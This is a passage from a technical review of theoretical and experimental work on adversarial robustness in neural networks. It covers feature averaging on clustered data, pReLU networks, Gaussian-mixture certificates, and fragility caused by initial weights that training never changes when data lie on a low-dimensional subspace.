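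The researchers varied this setup one quantity at a time. Averaging persisted with up to 50,000 training examples, with twice or half the ratio of centre to noise, with slightly correlated centres, and with centres whose norms ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original. They conclude from further runs that averaging requires a small learning rate and small initial weights. These runs compare the directions of the weights, so they do not establish that the other networks were more robust. At the largest initial scale, a neuron's random initial weights have norm 0.055 and the update rule adds a component of norm only about 0.07, so the initial weights can obscure the average that training adds.

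The researchers also tested this on CIFAR-10 images, merging the ten classes into two groups of five. They replaced the final layer of a deep network already trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer ReLU network, and treated the mean feature vector of each original class as a cluster centre. Training on the two group labels again gave averaging, and training on the ten original labels gave decoupling. The results were similar with features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP's features for CIFAR-10 images form roughly perpendicular clusters.

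The researchers also trained deep networks from scratch on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd versus even digits in MNIST. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps on the input. As the perturbation grew, networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than networks trained on two labels. This held under ℓ2 attacks for the synthetic data and both image datasets, and under ℓ∞ attacks for the image datasets. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list their values.

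In these attacks, the two-class output was the difference between the summed raw outputs of each class, without the softmax that the theorem uses. On the synthetic data, an attacker can therefore add a little of all five opposing centres at once and have each addition count in full. For perfectly decoupled neurons, the radius at a centre is then √(d/(k₋ + 1)), or about 22.6. This is larger than the averaging network's 17.5 but well short of 39.2, so the synthetic comparison understates what cluster labels can achieve.

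The image experiments compare training on ten labels with training on two artificially coarse ones. Networks trained on the usual ten CIFAR-10 labels are still fragile, so applying the remedy to them would require labels for groups within each class. Such labels take effort to collect, and the groups may not be known. *Feature Averaging* cites two earlier studies in which annotating the parts of objects made image classifiers more robust.

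### Adversarial training on the same clusters

*Feature Averaging* also tests adversarial training on two class labels, using the synthetic data, 50 neurons per class, and ℓ2 perturbations found by projected gradient descent. Training at a perturbation size of 40 gave the best robustness. The neurons moved towards single cluster centres, though less cleanly than with cluster labels. Robust accuracy was much higher than with standard training on two labels, but slightly lower than with training on cluster labels.

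The averaging network's radius helps explain the change. At size 40, and even at size 20, which the researchers also tried, the worst perturbation pushes nearly every input across the network's boundary. Larger weights in the averaging direction would then increase the adversarial loss, so training cannot drive the loss to zero by growing them. This argument rules out the averaging network as the place where training ends, but it does not establish where training ends instead.

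No published proof appears to settle that question for ReLU networks on these clusters. The analysis of early alignment does not carry over directly to adversarial training. In standard training, the neurons move independently at first because the output is close to zero. In adversarial training, the worst perturbation depends on the direction in which the output changes fastest. That direction depends on all the neurons together, however small their weights are, so the neurons affect one another's movement from the first step.

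The closest result is by Li and Li (2025), who prove in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses fragile ones. They study a convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU under ℓ∞ perturbations, on data with separate robust and fragile features for each class. Perpendicular clusters don't have separate robust and fragile features. The averaging network and the decoupled network use the same cluster centres and differ only in how their neurons combine them.

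## The same clusters with a different activation: gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust classifier

In 2024, Min and Vidal proposed changing only a network's activation function to keep the network from averaging the clusters. In 2025, they proved that gradient flow on the changed network comes close to the best robustness any classifier can have.

All the radii below are on the scale where the k perpendicular centres have norm 1 and the noise has variance α²/d per coordinate.

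### The largest possible radius

Adding the same noise vector to a centre μᵢ of class +1 and a centre μⱼ of class −1, which are √2 apart, gives two equally likely inputs. Their midpoint is √2/2, or about 0.71, from each. A classifier has to give the midpoint a single label, so an attacker who can move inputs by √2/2 can make it misclassify at least one of the two.

The argument extends to many clusters. For a fixed noise vector, each pair of opposing clusters has a midpoint. If every positive cluster has a midpoint that the classifier labels −1, the attack works on every positive cluster. Otherwise, some positive cluster has only midpoints labelled +1. Every negative cluster shares one of these midpoints, so the attack works on every negative cluster. Min and Vidal conclude that for attacks of size √2/2, the robust error of any classifier is at least the smaller class's share of the clusters.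 With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, this minimum is 40 per cent, which a classifier can achieve by labelling everything +1.

A suitable classifier can withstand slightly smaller perturbations on almost all inputs. The Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on unperturbed inputs, compares the sum of exp(d μᵢ·x/α²) over the positive centres with the same sum over the negative ones. When α²/d is small, the largest term dominates each sum, so the classifier gives an input the label of its nearest centre. Min and Vidal prove that the Bayes classifier withstands perturbations of length (√2 − ν)/2 on all but a fraction 2k·exp(−dν²/(64α²)) of inputs. For 20 clusters in dimension 2,000 with α = 0.1, setting ν = 0.05 guarantees a radius of 0.68 on 98 per cent of inputs.

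Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict on these data, although they can for overlapping Gaussian classes. The averaging network is also accurate, but its radius is only 1/√k, or 0.22 for 20 clusters.

### The pReLU network

A pReLU network has the form

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is a two-layer ReLU network without biases. For an input x of norm 1, each neuron's output is that of a ReLU neuron multiplied by the (p−1)-th power of the cosine of the angle between wⱼ and x. With p = 3, for example, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input outputs a quarter of what a ReLU neuron would. Dividing by ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1) keeps the network homogeneous of the same degree as a ReLU network.

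The network that training should find has its neurons aligned with single centres, and computes

F(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μᵢ·x)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μⱼ·x)^p,

where the sums run over the positive and the negative centres. Its robustness depends on p. Suppose that an attacker starts at a positive centre, lowers the component along it by a, and raises the components along the negative centres by b₁, b₂ and so on. The output reaches zero when (1 − a)^p equals the sum of the bⱼ^p.

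With p = 1, small pushes towards all k₋ negative centres count in full, as they do in the decoupled network without a softmax, and the radius is only 1/√(k₋ + 1), or 0.33 for eight negative clusters. With p above 2, a small push almost disappears when raised to the power p, so the attacker's best strategy is to move towards a single negative centre, which takes a perturbation of length √2/2. At p = 2, the two strategies need perturbations of the same length. In 2024, Min and Vidal proved that for every p ≥ 2, F withstands perturbations of any length below √2/2 on nearly all inputs, provided that d/α² is large enough.

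### Why p has to exceed 2

F is robust at p = 2, but training finds it only for larger p. This difference arises in the early alignment phase. We can score a direction by the sum of the p-th powers of its cosines with the class's centres, counting negative cosines as zero. Apart from repulsion by the other class, a neuron moves in the direction that increases this score fastest.

For a class with four centres, the average direction has a cosine of ½ with each of them, while a single centre has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the rest:

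| p | Score of the average direction | Score of a single centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

With m centres, the average scores m^(1−p/2), so the threshold is p = 2 for any number of centres.

The scores compare only the possible destinations. To see what happens on the way, let cᵢ be a neuron's cosine with centre i of its own class. The equation of motion in Min and Vidal's proof gives, without noise,

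d/dt log cᵢ = p·cᵢ^(p−2) − (a term that is the same for every centre).

Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.4 with one centre and 0.2 with another. With p = 3, the first terms are 1.2 and 0.6, so the ratio of the larger cosine to the smaller grows until the neuron points at the first centre alone. With p = 1, they are 2.5 and 5, so the ratio shrinks, which produces the average. With p = 2, both are 2, so the ratio stays constant and the neuron keeps its initial mixture.

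Comparing the size of the weights gives the same threshold, p = 2. Averaging m centres in one neuron requires a squared norm of 2√m with a ReLU and 2m^(p/2) with the new activation, while using one neuron per centre requires 2m in total with either. For four centres, averaging requires 4 when p = 1 and 16 when p = 3, compared with 8 for separate neurons.

A very large p causes a different problem. Min and Vidal pointed out in 2024 that as p grows, a neuron's output and gradient vanish for almost every input, which stalls training. By the equation above, a neuron starting from a cosine of 0.05 needs a time of about 1/(p(p − 2)·0.05^(p−2)) to turn towards its centre. This time is about 7 for p = 3 and 6,700 for p = 6.

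### Alignment, then growth

The 2025 proof follows the two phases that Boursier and colleagues used for ReLU networks on perpendicular inputs. In the alignment phase, a positive neuron turns towards the positive centre closest to it in angle at the start, and a negative neuron turns towards its closest negative centre. After a time of order log(1/α), each such neuron's cosine with its centre is within order α² of 1. A neuron that starts with no positive cosine to any centre of its class stays too small to matter.

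The starting directions therefore determine which neurons learn which cluster. They matter much less for ReLU networks, which learn only the two averages.

In the growth phase, let z be the sum of ‖wⱼ‖² over the neurons aligned with a particular cluster. The output weights have the same size as the input weights, so z is also the size of the network's output at that cluster's centre. With the squared loss, z grows at a rate proportional to z(1 − z), so it levels off at 1 however many neurons share the cluster. An uneven split, such as thirty neurons on one cluster and one on another, therefore still ends with outputs of size 1 at both centres.

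The neurons also have to stay aligned while they grow. A neuron near one cluster centre is almost perpendicular to the others, and with p > 2 the other clusters affect its direction very weakly. Min and Vidal show that the cosine between the neuron and its centre falls at a rate of at most order α⁴, or α^p if p is below 4. Since the proof allows a loss of order α², alignment lasts for a time of at least order 1/α^(p−2) for p up to 4, and 1/α² beyond that. Growth takes only a time of order log(1/α), so it finishes before alignment is lost if α is small enough.

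### What the theorem requires

Let p be any number above 2. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem assumes:

- a sufficiently small α, and a dimension d of at least order 1/α²
- the same number of training examples from every cluster, between order 1/α² and order e^(1/α²)
- the squared loss, ½(y − N(x))²
- initial weights of order α^(8k), with each output weight equal in size to the norm of its neuron's input weights
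- for each centre, at least one neuron of the matching sign that starts closer to it than to any other centre of its class
- a constant gap between every neuron's starting direction and the boundaries where its nearest centre would change or where it would lose its last positive cosine.

With high probability over the training set, there is then a period of training when the loss is at most of order α⁴ and N(x) is within order α² of F(x) for every input of norm 1. If training stops during this period, the network withstands perturbations of length √2/2 minus a term of order α^(2/p) on all but a fraction of order e^(−1/α²) of new inputs.

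The term α^(2/p) shrinks slowly. If the distance between N and F were exactly α², the paper's bound would guarantee some robustness only for α below about 0.07 when p = 3, and below about 0.03 when p = 4. (The proof treats the output as proportional to the input's length, although it grows with the length's p-th power. Correcting this does not change the stated bound.)

A wide network with random initial weights easily satisfies the requirement of one neuron per centre. With 200 neurons, about 100 have each sign, and the chance that some centre among 12 has no neuron closest to it is roughly 0.2 per cent. Random weights do not satisfy the gap requirement, because in dimension d a random direction has a cosine of only about 1/√d with every centre, or 0.02 for d = 2,000. All the boundaries are therefore close by, and they get closer as d grows.

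Min and Vidal describe an initial "burn-in" period in which a randomly initialized neuron settles on a cluster, and the particular training examples can determine which one. With a constant gap, every example in the nearest cluster activates the neuron from the start, so the proof can skip this period. Analysing the burn-in period is the most difficult of the open problems they list.

The other restrictions look less serious. The alignment phase works the same way for the exponential and logistic losses, because all these losses have the same slope at zero output, up to a constant factor. Under the exponential loss, z then grows without stopping, at a rate proportional to z·e^(−z). Min and Vidal have no closed-form solution for that equation, so they leave the extension open. The theorem also gives no guarantee after the time window it covers. They expect an existing convergence result to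 show that training goes on to reach a minimum of the loss, as it did for Boursier and colleagues.

### Synthetic experiments

The main experiment of the 2025 paper used 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in dimension 2,000. A two-layer network of 200 pReLU neurons with p = 3, trained by stochastic gradient descent from small random weights, was nearly as robust as the Bayes classifier. A ReLU network of the same size was far more fragile. So were a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network, and logistic regression, so adding depth or changing the activation arbitrarily is not enough to make a network robust on this data.

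Min and Vidal tested the gap requirement in a second experiment, with ten clusters in dimension 1,000 and α = 0.1. The initial scale was 10⁻⁷, whereas the theorem's α^(8k) would be 10⁻⁸⁰. They compared random starting directions with directions nudged towards randomly chosen centres. Both networks converged to F within 600 steps, but the neurons with random directions took longer to align, as one would expect if they first have to settle on a cluster.

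Two changes to the main experiment made the pReLU network fragile. The first was to draw the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.5 per entry instead of 0.01. The second was to remove the division by ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1). Without the division, the network can still represent exactly the same functions, because the output weights can absorb the missing factor. It still reached perfect accuracy on the 20,000 training examples, but gradient descent found a less robust function. The paper does not prove why this happens, but the result cannot be explained only by which functions the network can express.

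In their 2024 experiments, Min and Vidal also checked the individual neurons of a wider network, with 2,000 neurons and p = 3. Each of the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed at a single cluster centre, and together they covered all ten clusters. When the number of clusters rose from 10 to 20, the ReLU network became more fragile, while the pReLU network stayed robust.

### Real images

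Min and Vidal also tested pReLU networks on data that do not satisfy the assumptions of their 2024 paper. One task was to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, where each digit forms a natural cluster. After they subtracted the mean image, two images of the same digit usually had a large positive correlation, and two images of different digits usually had a small or negative one. Networks with larger p were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and those with p above 1 were also slightly more accurate on unperturbed images.

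The theorem's mechanism does not explain this result, because the neurons did not learn individual digits. The training also used Adam and initial weights of ordinary size. Min and Vidal observed that the hidden layer's outputs varied in more independent directions when p was larger, and they conjecture that this accounts for the robustness.

The gains were just as clear when the task was to recognise the ten digits themselves, with no hidden clusters built into the labels. A typical image has a Euclidean norm of about 9. Averages over five runs, in per cent, were:

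| Attack | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| ℓ2, size 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| ℓ2, size 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| ℓ1, size 5 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| ℓ1, size 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Increasing p from 1 to 2 brings the largest improvement in every row with an attack, even though p = 2 does not satisfy the theorem's condition. This is further evidence that something other than alignment with cluster centres contributes to robustness.

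These figures may also overstate the robustness of the pReLU networks. A gradient-based attack can show that a network is fragile but cannot prove that it is robust, and pReLU neurons give the attack little useful gradient information. For example, at a cluster centre in the synthetic data, the neurons of every opposing cluster have zero gradient when p > 1, so the gradient does not indicate where the nearest opposing centre is. The theorem rules out weaknesses that the attack missed on the synthetic data, but there is no such guarantee for MNIST.

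In a last experiment, Min and Vidal trained pReLU networks of 2,000 neurons on features from a ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on the ImageNet collection. They sorted the 256 object classes of Caltech-256 into ten groups without regard to meaning, so that each group contained many clusters, and trained the networks to predict the group. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p.

### Is the activation chosen to fit the answer?

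pReLU networks may succeed because their designers knew the data. A neuron that responds mainly to inputs close to its own direction suits round clusters in perpendicular directions, and the condition p > 2 comes from that geometry. The theorem does not cover correlated centres, or classes that do not consist of clusters. A neuron's output also grows like the p-th power of the input's norm, so Min and Vidal had to normalise the images to keep training stable.

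The objection is right that the 2025 theorem does not show standard training to be robust in general, but changing the activation requires much less prior knowledge than the other remedies for these clusters. The robust network that Frei and colleagues built by hand needs the location of every centre and carefully chosen biases, and gradient flow cannot reach it. The remedy in *Feature Averaging* needs a cluster label for every training example. A pReLU network needs only a value of p, because training finds the number of clusters and their positions from examples labelled only with one of the two classes.

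The ReLU is also a design choice, and on these data its bias toward averages causes the fragility. Together, the two theorems show that neither gradient descent nor the absence of adversarial examples in training is enough to make a network fragile on perpendicular clusters. The MNIST results suggest that larger p also helps on other data, but no theorem yet explains why.

### Fitting the mixture directly

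If the data are known to form Gaussian clusters, one can also estimate the clusters directly instead of analyzing what gradient descent finds. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues did this with the features of a pretrained network in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026). They fit one Gaussian to each class, with its own mean and covariance matrix, and assigned each input to the class with the highest probability, a classical method called quadratic discriminant analysis.

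The advantage is a certificate, a radius within which no perturbation can change the predicted class. When all classes have the same covariance, this radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close that gap. For two round clusters with perpendicular centres of norm 1, the radius at each centre is √2/2, which is the limit Min and Vidal proved. When the covariances differ, the formula needs a correction term.

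Emmanouilidis and colleagues certify images by dividing the radius in feature space by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the features can move when the image changes slightly. The features only need to be close to a Gaussian mixture. If their distribution differs from the fitted mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most κ, the share of certified inputs falls by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 lowers the share by at most 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

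On CIFAR-10, the method classified 90.1 per cent of unperturbed images correctly and certified 78.2 per cent against perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, while the best earlier method in the comparison certified 60.2 per cent. At size 1, the lead shrank to 40.5 per cent against 39.5. On ImageNet, the method certified 45.7 per cent at size 1 and took 2.7 minutes per image. DensePure, which first cleans the image with a diffusion model, certified 67.0 per cent but took about 36 minutes per image.

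These figures are weaker than strict certificates because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from samples. If the estimate is too low, the true radius is smaller than the certified one. They support the Gaussian assumption with a test of skewness and tail weight, which every class passed, but passing this test does not give the upper bound on divergence that the theorem needs.

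The method also does not show that ordinary training produces robust features. Its encoder, FARE-4, is a version of CLIP that other researchers had already fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Emmanouilidis and colleagues then trained additional layers with a loss that pushes the classes towards perpendicular subspaces and round, Gaussian shapes. Training therefore partly creates the mixture structure that Min and Vidal assume in the data.

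## Data on a low-dimensional subspace: initial weights that training never changes

A ReLU network trained on clustered data is fragile because of the weights it learns, but weights that training never changes can also make a network fragile. Suppose every training input lies in a subspace, as points in three-dimensional space might all lie on one plane through the origin. Gradient descent then leaves the part of a neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace at its random initial value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that an attacker can use these unchanged weights to flip the network's answer with a small perturbation perpendicular to the subspace.

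In the theorems below, inputs have norm √d unless stated otherwise.

### Why the leftover weights stay fixed

The network has m neurons and no biases:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

Each output weight uᵢ is set at random to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed during training. The entries of each wᵢ start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation β, usually 1/√d. The training inputs lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ. The codimension ℓ is the number of independent directions perpendicular to P.

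If neuron i is active on an example (x, y), the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to wᵢ is

−y uᵢ x / (1 + e^(yN(x))),

and otherwise it is zero. In both cases it is a multiple of x, so it lies in P. Every training step therefore moves wᵢ within P, and the perpendicular part, rᵢ, stays at its initial value. This holds for any learning rate, any number of steps and any arrangement of the training inputs within P.

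Since rᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P, the leftover weights affect neither the training loss nor accuracy on new inputs from P. They change the network's output only for inputs outside P. With β = 1/√d, each rᵢ has length about √(ℓ/d), which is nearly the whole initial length of wᵢ when P has few dimensions.

The linear classifier of Charles and colleagues has the same defect when trained on the single input (1, 0), because its second weight never changes. Li and Li find that a convolutional network similarly retains part of its initial weights. In a simplified version of their setting, each neuron's weights are a combination of the data's features plus the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all those features.

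### Untrained networks are fragile

In the directions perpendicular to P, the trained network still has its random initial weights, and earlier work had already shown that networks with random weights are fragile. The reason is easiest to see for a linear function w·x, where w is a random unit vector. For any fixed input x of norm √d, w is almost perpendicular to x, so w·x is only about 1 in size. Moving x a distance of about 1 along w is enough to change the sign of w·x.

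*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved a similar result for random ReLU networks whose layers are each much narrower than the one before. For most inputs x, gradient flow on the input flips the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extended this to two-layer networks with more neurons than input dimensions, and showed that one gradient step is enough. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is nearly linear over those distances.

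The next papers removed most of the restrictions on architecture. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. It also showed that the result fails if the depth grows polynomially with d, because a random network then computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) dropped the upper limit on width and allowed a much wider class of activations.

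*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a simpler proof that also covers convolutional networks. If a fully connected network has odd activation functions, then N(−x) = −N(x), so the output is positive on half of the sphere of inputs of a given norm and negative on the other half. When the input dimension d is high, nearly every point of a sphere lies within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d of any region that covers half of it, so nearly every input is close to the boundary between the two halves. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one does not show how to find the perturbation.

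These theorems don't cover trained networks, because they fix the input and draw the weights independently of it, while training makes the weights depend on the inputs. If training turns the linear function's w to point along x, for example, the output rises from about 1 to √d, and the distance to the boundary rises with it. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham attacked trained networks of two to eight layers that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. With the images rescaled to norm 28, a perturbation a few units long changed the classification for most of the 1,000 images they tried, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

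The leftover weights don't affect the training inside P, so they are still independent Gaussians after any number of steps, and the methods for random networks apply to them.

### Building the perturbation

Take an input x in P with N(x) > 0. The attacker adds up the leftover weights of the neurons with negative output weights, subtracts those of the neurons with positive output weights, and multiplies the result by a number α:

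z = α (Σ₋ rᵢ − Σ₊ rᵢ).

For a neuron with a negative output weight, rᵢ·z is α‖rᵢ‖², or about αℓ/d, plus the overlaps between rᵢ and the other leftovers. These overlaps have random signs and add up to only about α√(mℓ)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the first term dominates, so the perturbation raises the pre-activation of every such neuron. For the same reason, it lowers the pre-activation of every neuron with a positive output weight. Both changes reduce N, and a large enough α makes it negative. If N(x) starts negative, the attacker uses −z.

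Let s be the share of neurons that are active on x and have an output weight of the opposite sign to N(x). Melamed and colleagues prove that, if ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), then with high probability some z of this form flips the answer and satisfies

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · (|N(x)|/s) · √(d/ℓ).

For a general initial scale β, the same proof gives 8√2·|N(x)|/(sβ√ℓ). The perturbation is therefore shorter when the initial weights are larger or when more directions are perpendicular to the data.

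A simple argument also gives a lower bound on how long a perturbation z perpendicular to P must be to flip the answer. Such a perturbation changes the output by at most the sum of |rᵢ·z|/√m over the neurons, which is at most the length of Rz, where R is the matrix with rows rᵢ. Because R is Gaussian, it stretches a vector by a factor of at most about β(√m + √ℓ). To flip the answer, z must therefore have length at least about |N(x)|/(β(√m + √ℓ)). This bound matches the theorem up to a constant factor when m is much smaller than ℓ and a constant share of neurons opposes the answer.

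For example, let d = 10,000, let the data occupy 100 dimensions, and let the network have 20 neurons, five of which are active and oppose the answer. If the output is 1, the theorem guarantees a successful perturbation of length about 45, compared with an input norm of 100. Perpendicular perturbations shorter than about 0.96 cannot succeed. Averaging over random activation patterns suggests a successful perturbation needs a length of about 2.

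The condition on ℓ allows only 21 neurons at most in this example. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof technique. Their second theorem has no limit on width, but it concerns only the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If k neurons are active on x, the part of that gradient perpendicular to P has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), which is about ½ when half the neurons are active and ℓ is close to d. A large gradient suggests that a short adversarial perturbation exists but does not prove it, because the gradient could change as the input moves away from x.

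The direction of z is the same for every input in P, and only its sign and length vary. In this respect, z resembles the universal perturbation of Vardi and colleagues. But its direction depends on the random initial weights, not on the training data, so two networks trained from different initial weights have almost perpendicular attack directions. The unchanged initial weights can therefore explain why one perturbation works on many inputs, but not why attacks transfer between independently trained networks.

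### Longer training helps very slowly

The KKT theorem seems to contradict this result. At a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs, so their component perpendicular to P is zero. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) use this in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* to argue that the fragility comes from large initial weights and finite training, and disappears at convergence.

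Both theorems are correct, because the KKT theorem concerns only the direction of the weights. The learned weights outgrow the initial weights that training never changes, but only logarithmically, as in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues.

The length of the perturbation is proportional to the output N(x), which grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of training steps. Raising the output from 5 to 25 makes the network five times as robust in the perpendicular directions but takes about e²⁰ (500 million) times as many steps. Melamed and colleagues note that after a number of steps polynomial in d, the smallest correct-class output is at most a power of log d. For inputs with outputs of that size, the perturbation is much shorter than √d. If the output weights also train, they grow too and multiply the weight components that training never changes, so the distance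 to the boundary increases only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps.

### Two remedies

Starting from smaller weights shrinks the parts of the weights that training never changes. Melamed and colleagues prove that the perpendicular part of the gradient at x has length at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. With β = 1/(√2·d) instead of 1/√d, this bound is at most 1/√d, which suggests that an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d. Their theorem bounds only the gradient, but the stretching argument above turns that bound into a guarantee. In the example with 20 neurons and an output of 1, no perpendicular perturbation shorter than about 136 can flip the answer, which is more than the norm of the input.

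The other remedy is ℓ2 regularisation, also called weight decay, which adds (λ/2)Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss. Each step then multiplies rᵢ by 1 − ηλ, and the training data never add anything back. After T steps from the usual starting scale, the bound on the perpendicular gradient is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ · √(2kℓ/(md)).

The decay is exponential but can be slow. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the leftover initial weights halve about every 6,900 steps. For d = 10,000, they take about 50,000 steps to reach the same bound of 1/√d.

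Neither theorem guarantees that the network is robust to perturbations inside P. On the perpendicular clusters of *Feature Averaging*, for example, neurons with small initial weights still average the clusters.

Adversarial training should also shrink the leftover initial weights perpendicular to P, because perturbed examples lie outside P and produce gradients in those perpendicular directions. This happens in the linear example of Charles and colleagues. Haldar and colleagues argue informally that the same applies to neural networks, because a ball of perturbations around each example extends in every dimension of the input space.

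*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the data lie on a low-dimensional subspace. It bounds how much an attack can change the output of a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a graph from their features and links, and extends the bound to other deep networks. The bound rises with the size of the initial weights, but it also contains a factor of about 2ᵗ per layer after t training epochs, or about a million per layer after 20 epochs. Such a bound cannot establish that a network with larger initial weights is more fragile. The experiments are better evidence, since the choice of initialisation changed robustness under attack by up to 50 per cent without reducing performance on unperturbed data.

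### Experiments on flat data

Melamed and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on seven points along the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). They trained both layers and stopped when the smallest correct-class output reached 0.3. With default initial weights, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further away in that direction. A five-layer network on the same points and a two-layer network on 25 points in a plane behaved similarly.

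They then trained three-layer networks with 784 input coordinates on two datasets: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST images projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. They reduced only the first layer's initial weights and attacked 200 points from each dataset. As the initial weights shrank, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed longer perturbations, while attacks confined to the data's subspace needed almost the same length as before. These results match the theory's predictions, although the theorems don't cover networks this deep.

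### Real images are only nearly flat

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 contain 95 per cent of the variance. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5 per cent, so on average each has about 1/250 of the variance of a main direction. Gradient descent does change the weights along these directions, but slowly.

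*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proves that logistic regression and two-layer linear networks converge more slowly in directions where the data has lower variance. The loss curves most sharply along the high-variance directions, which limits the learning rate and makes training slow in the others. The delay matters when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. For example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but only a beak separates a hummingbird from a large insect. If the beak feature has little variance, training takes a long time to give it enough weight.

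Low variance causes a different problem here from zero variance, because the weight on the beak should grow, whereas the weights perpendicular to a subspace should shrink to zero. In the experiments, much longer training made the networks considerably more robust, as did second-order optimisers, which adjust the step in each direction to the curvature of the loss.

Networks must also be fragile inside the subspace. If the perpendicular directions were the only weakness, projecting images onto their main directions of variation before classifying them would make networks robust, but Haldar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this projection did not help as expected.

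### Curved and shifted data

The argument about unchanged initial weights fails when the data lie on a curved surface, or manifold. For example, a circle around the origin is one-dimensional, but its points span the whole plane, so gradient descent can change every part of a neuron's weights. Melamed and colleagues therefore leave open the question of when small perturbations perpendicular to a manifold exist.

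An earlier experimental paper, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Adi Shamir, 2021), proposed that training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves very close to the manifold containing the images, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training example on its correct side. On this account, adversarial examples lie just beyond the dimples, and adversarial training mainly makes the dimples deeper.

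Haldar and colleagues study clustered data in which each cluster lies in its own copy of a low-dimensional subspace, shifted by a random vector, and the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. They prove that at every KKT point, a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace flips the network's prediction. Its ℓ∞ size tends to zero as the number of perpendicular directions grows, because the attacker can spread it over more coordinates. The proven bound on its ℓ2 length does not shrink in this way, and is no better than the bound for attacks inside the subspace.

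This fragility comes from learned weights, not from weights left over from initialization, so it persists after unlimited training. The shifts are part of the training data, so the network learns weights along them, much as it does along the cluster centres in Frei and colleagues' theorem. In simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly.

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST images, which leaves the distances between images unchanged. Wider borders made convolutional networks more fragile under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. In another experiment, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. One estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension stayed near 30 at all three resolutions, but robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell as the resolution rose. Part of this decline is automatic, since changing every pixel by the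 same amount gives a perturbation with five times the ℓ2 length at 320 pixels as at 64.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026) reports a larger comparison on image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. On one of them, VegSeed, the average squared change per pixel in a successful attack fell about 15-fold as resolution rose from 64 to 400. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation grew about 1.6-fold, but the norm of an image grows about 6.3-fold over the same range, so the perturbation became about four times smaller relative to the image. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

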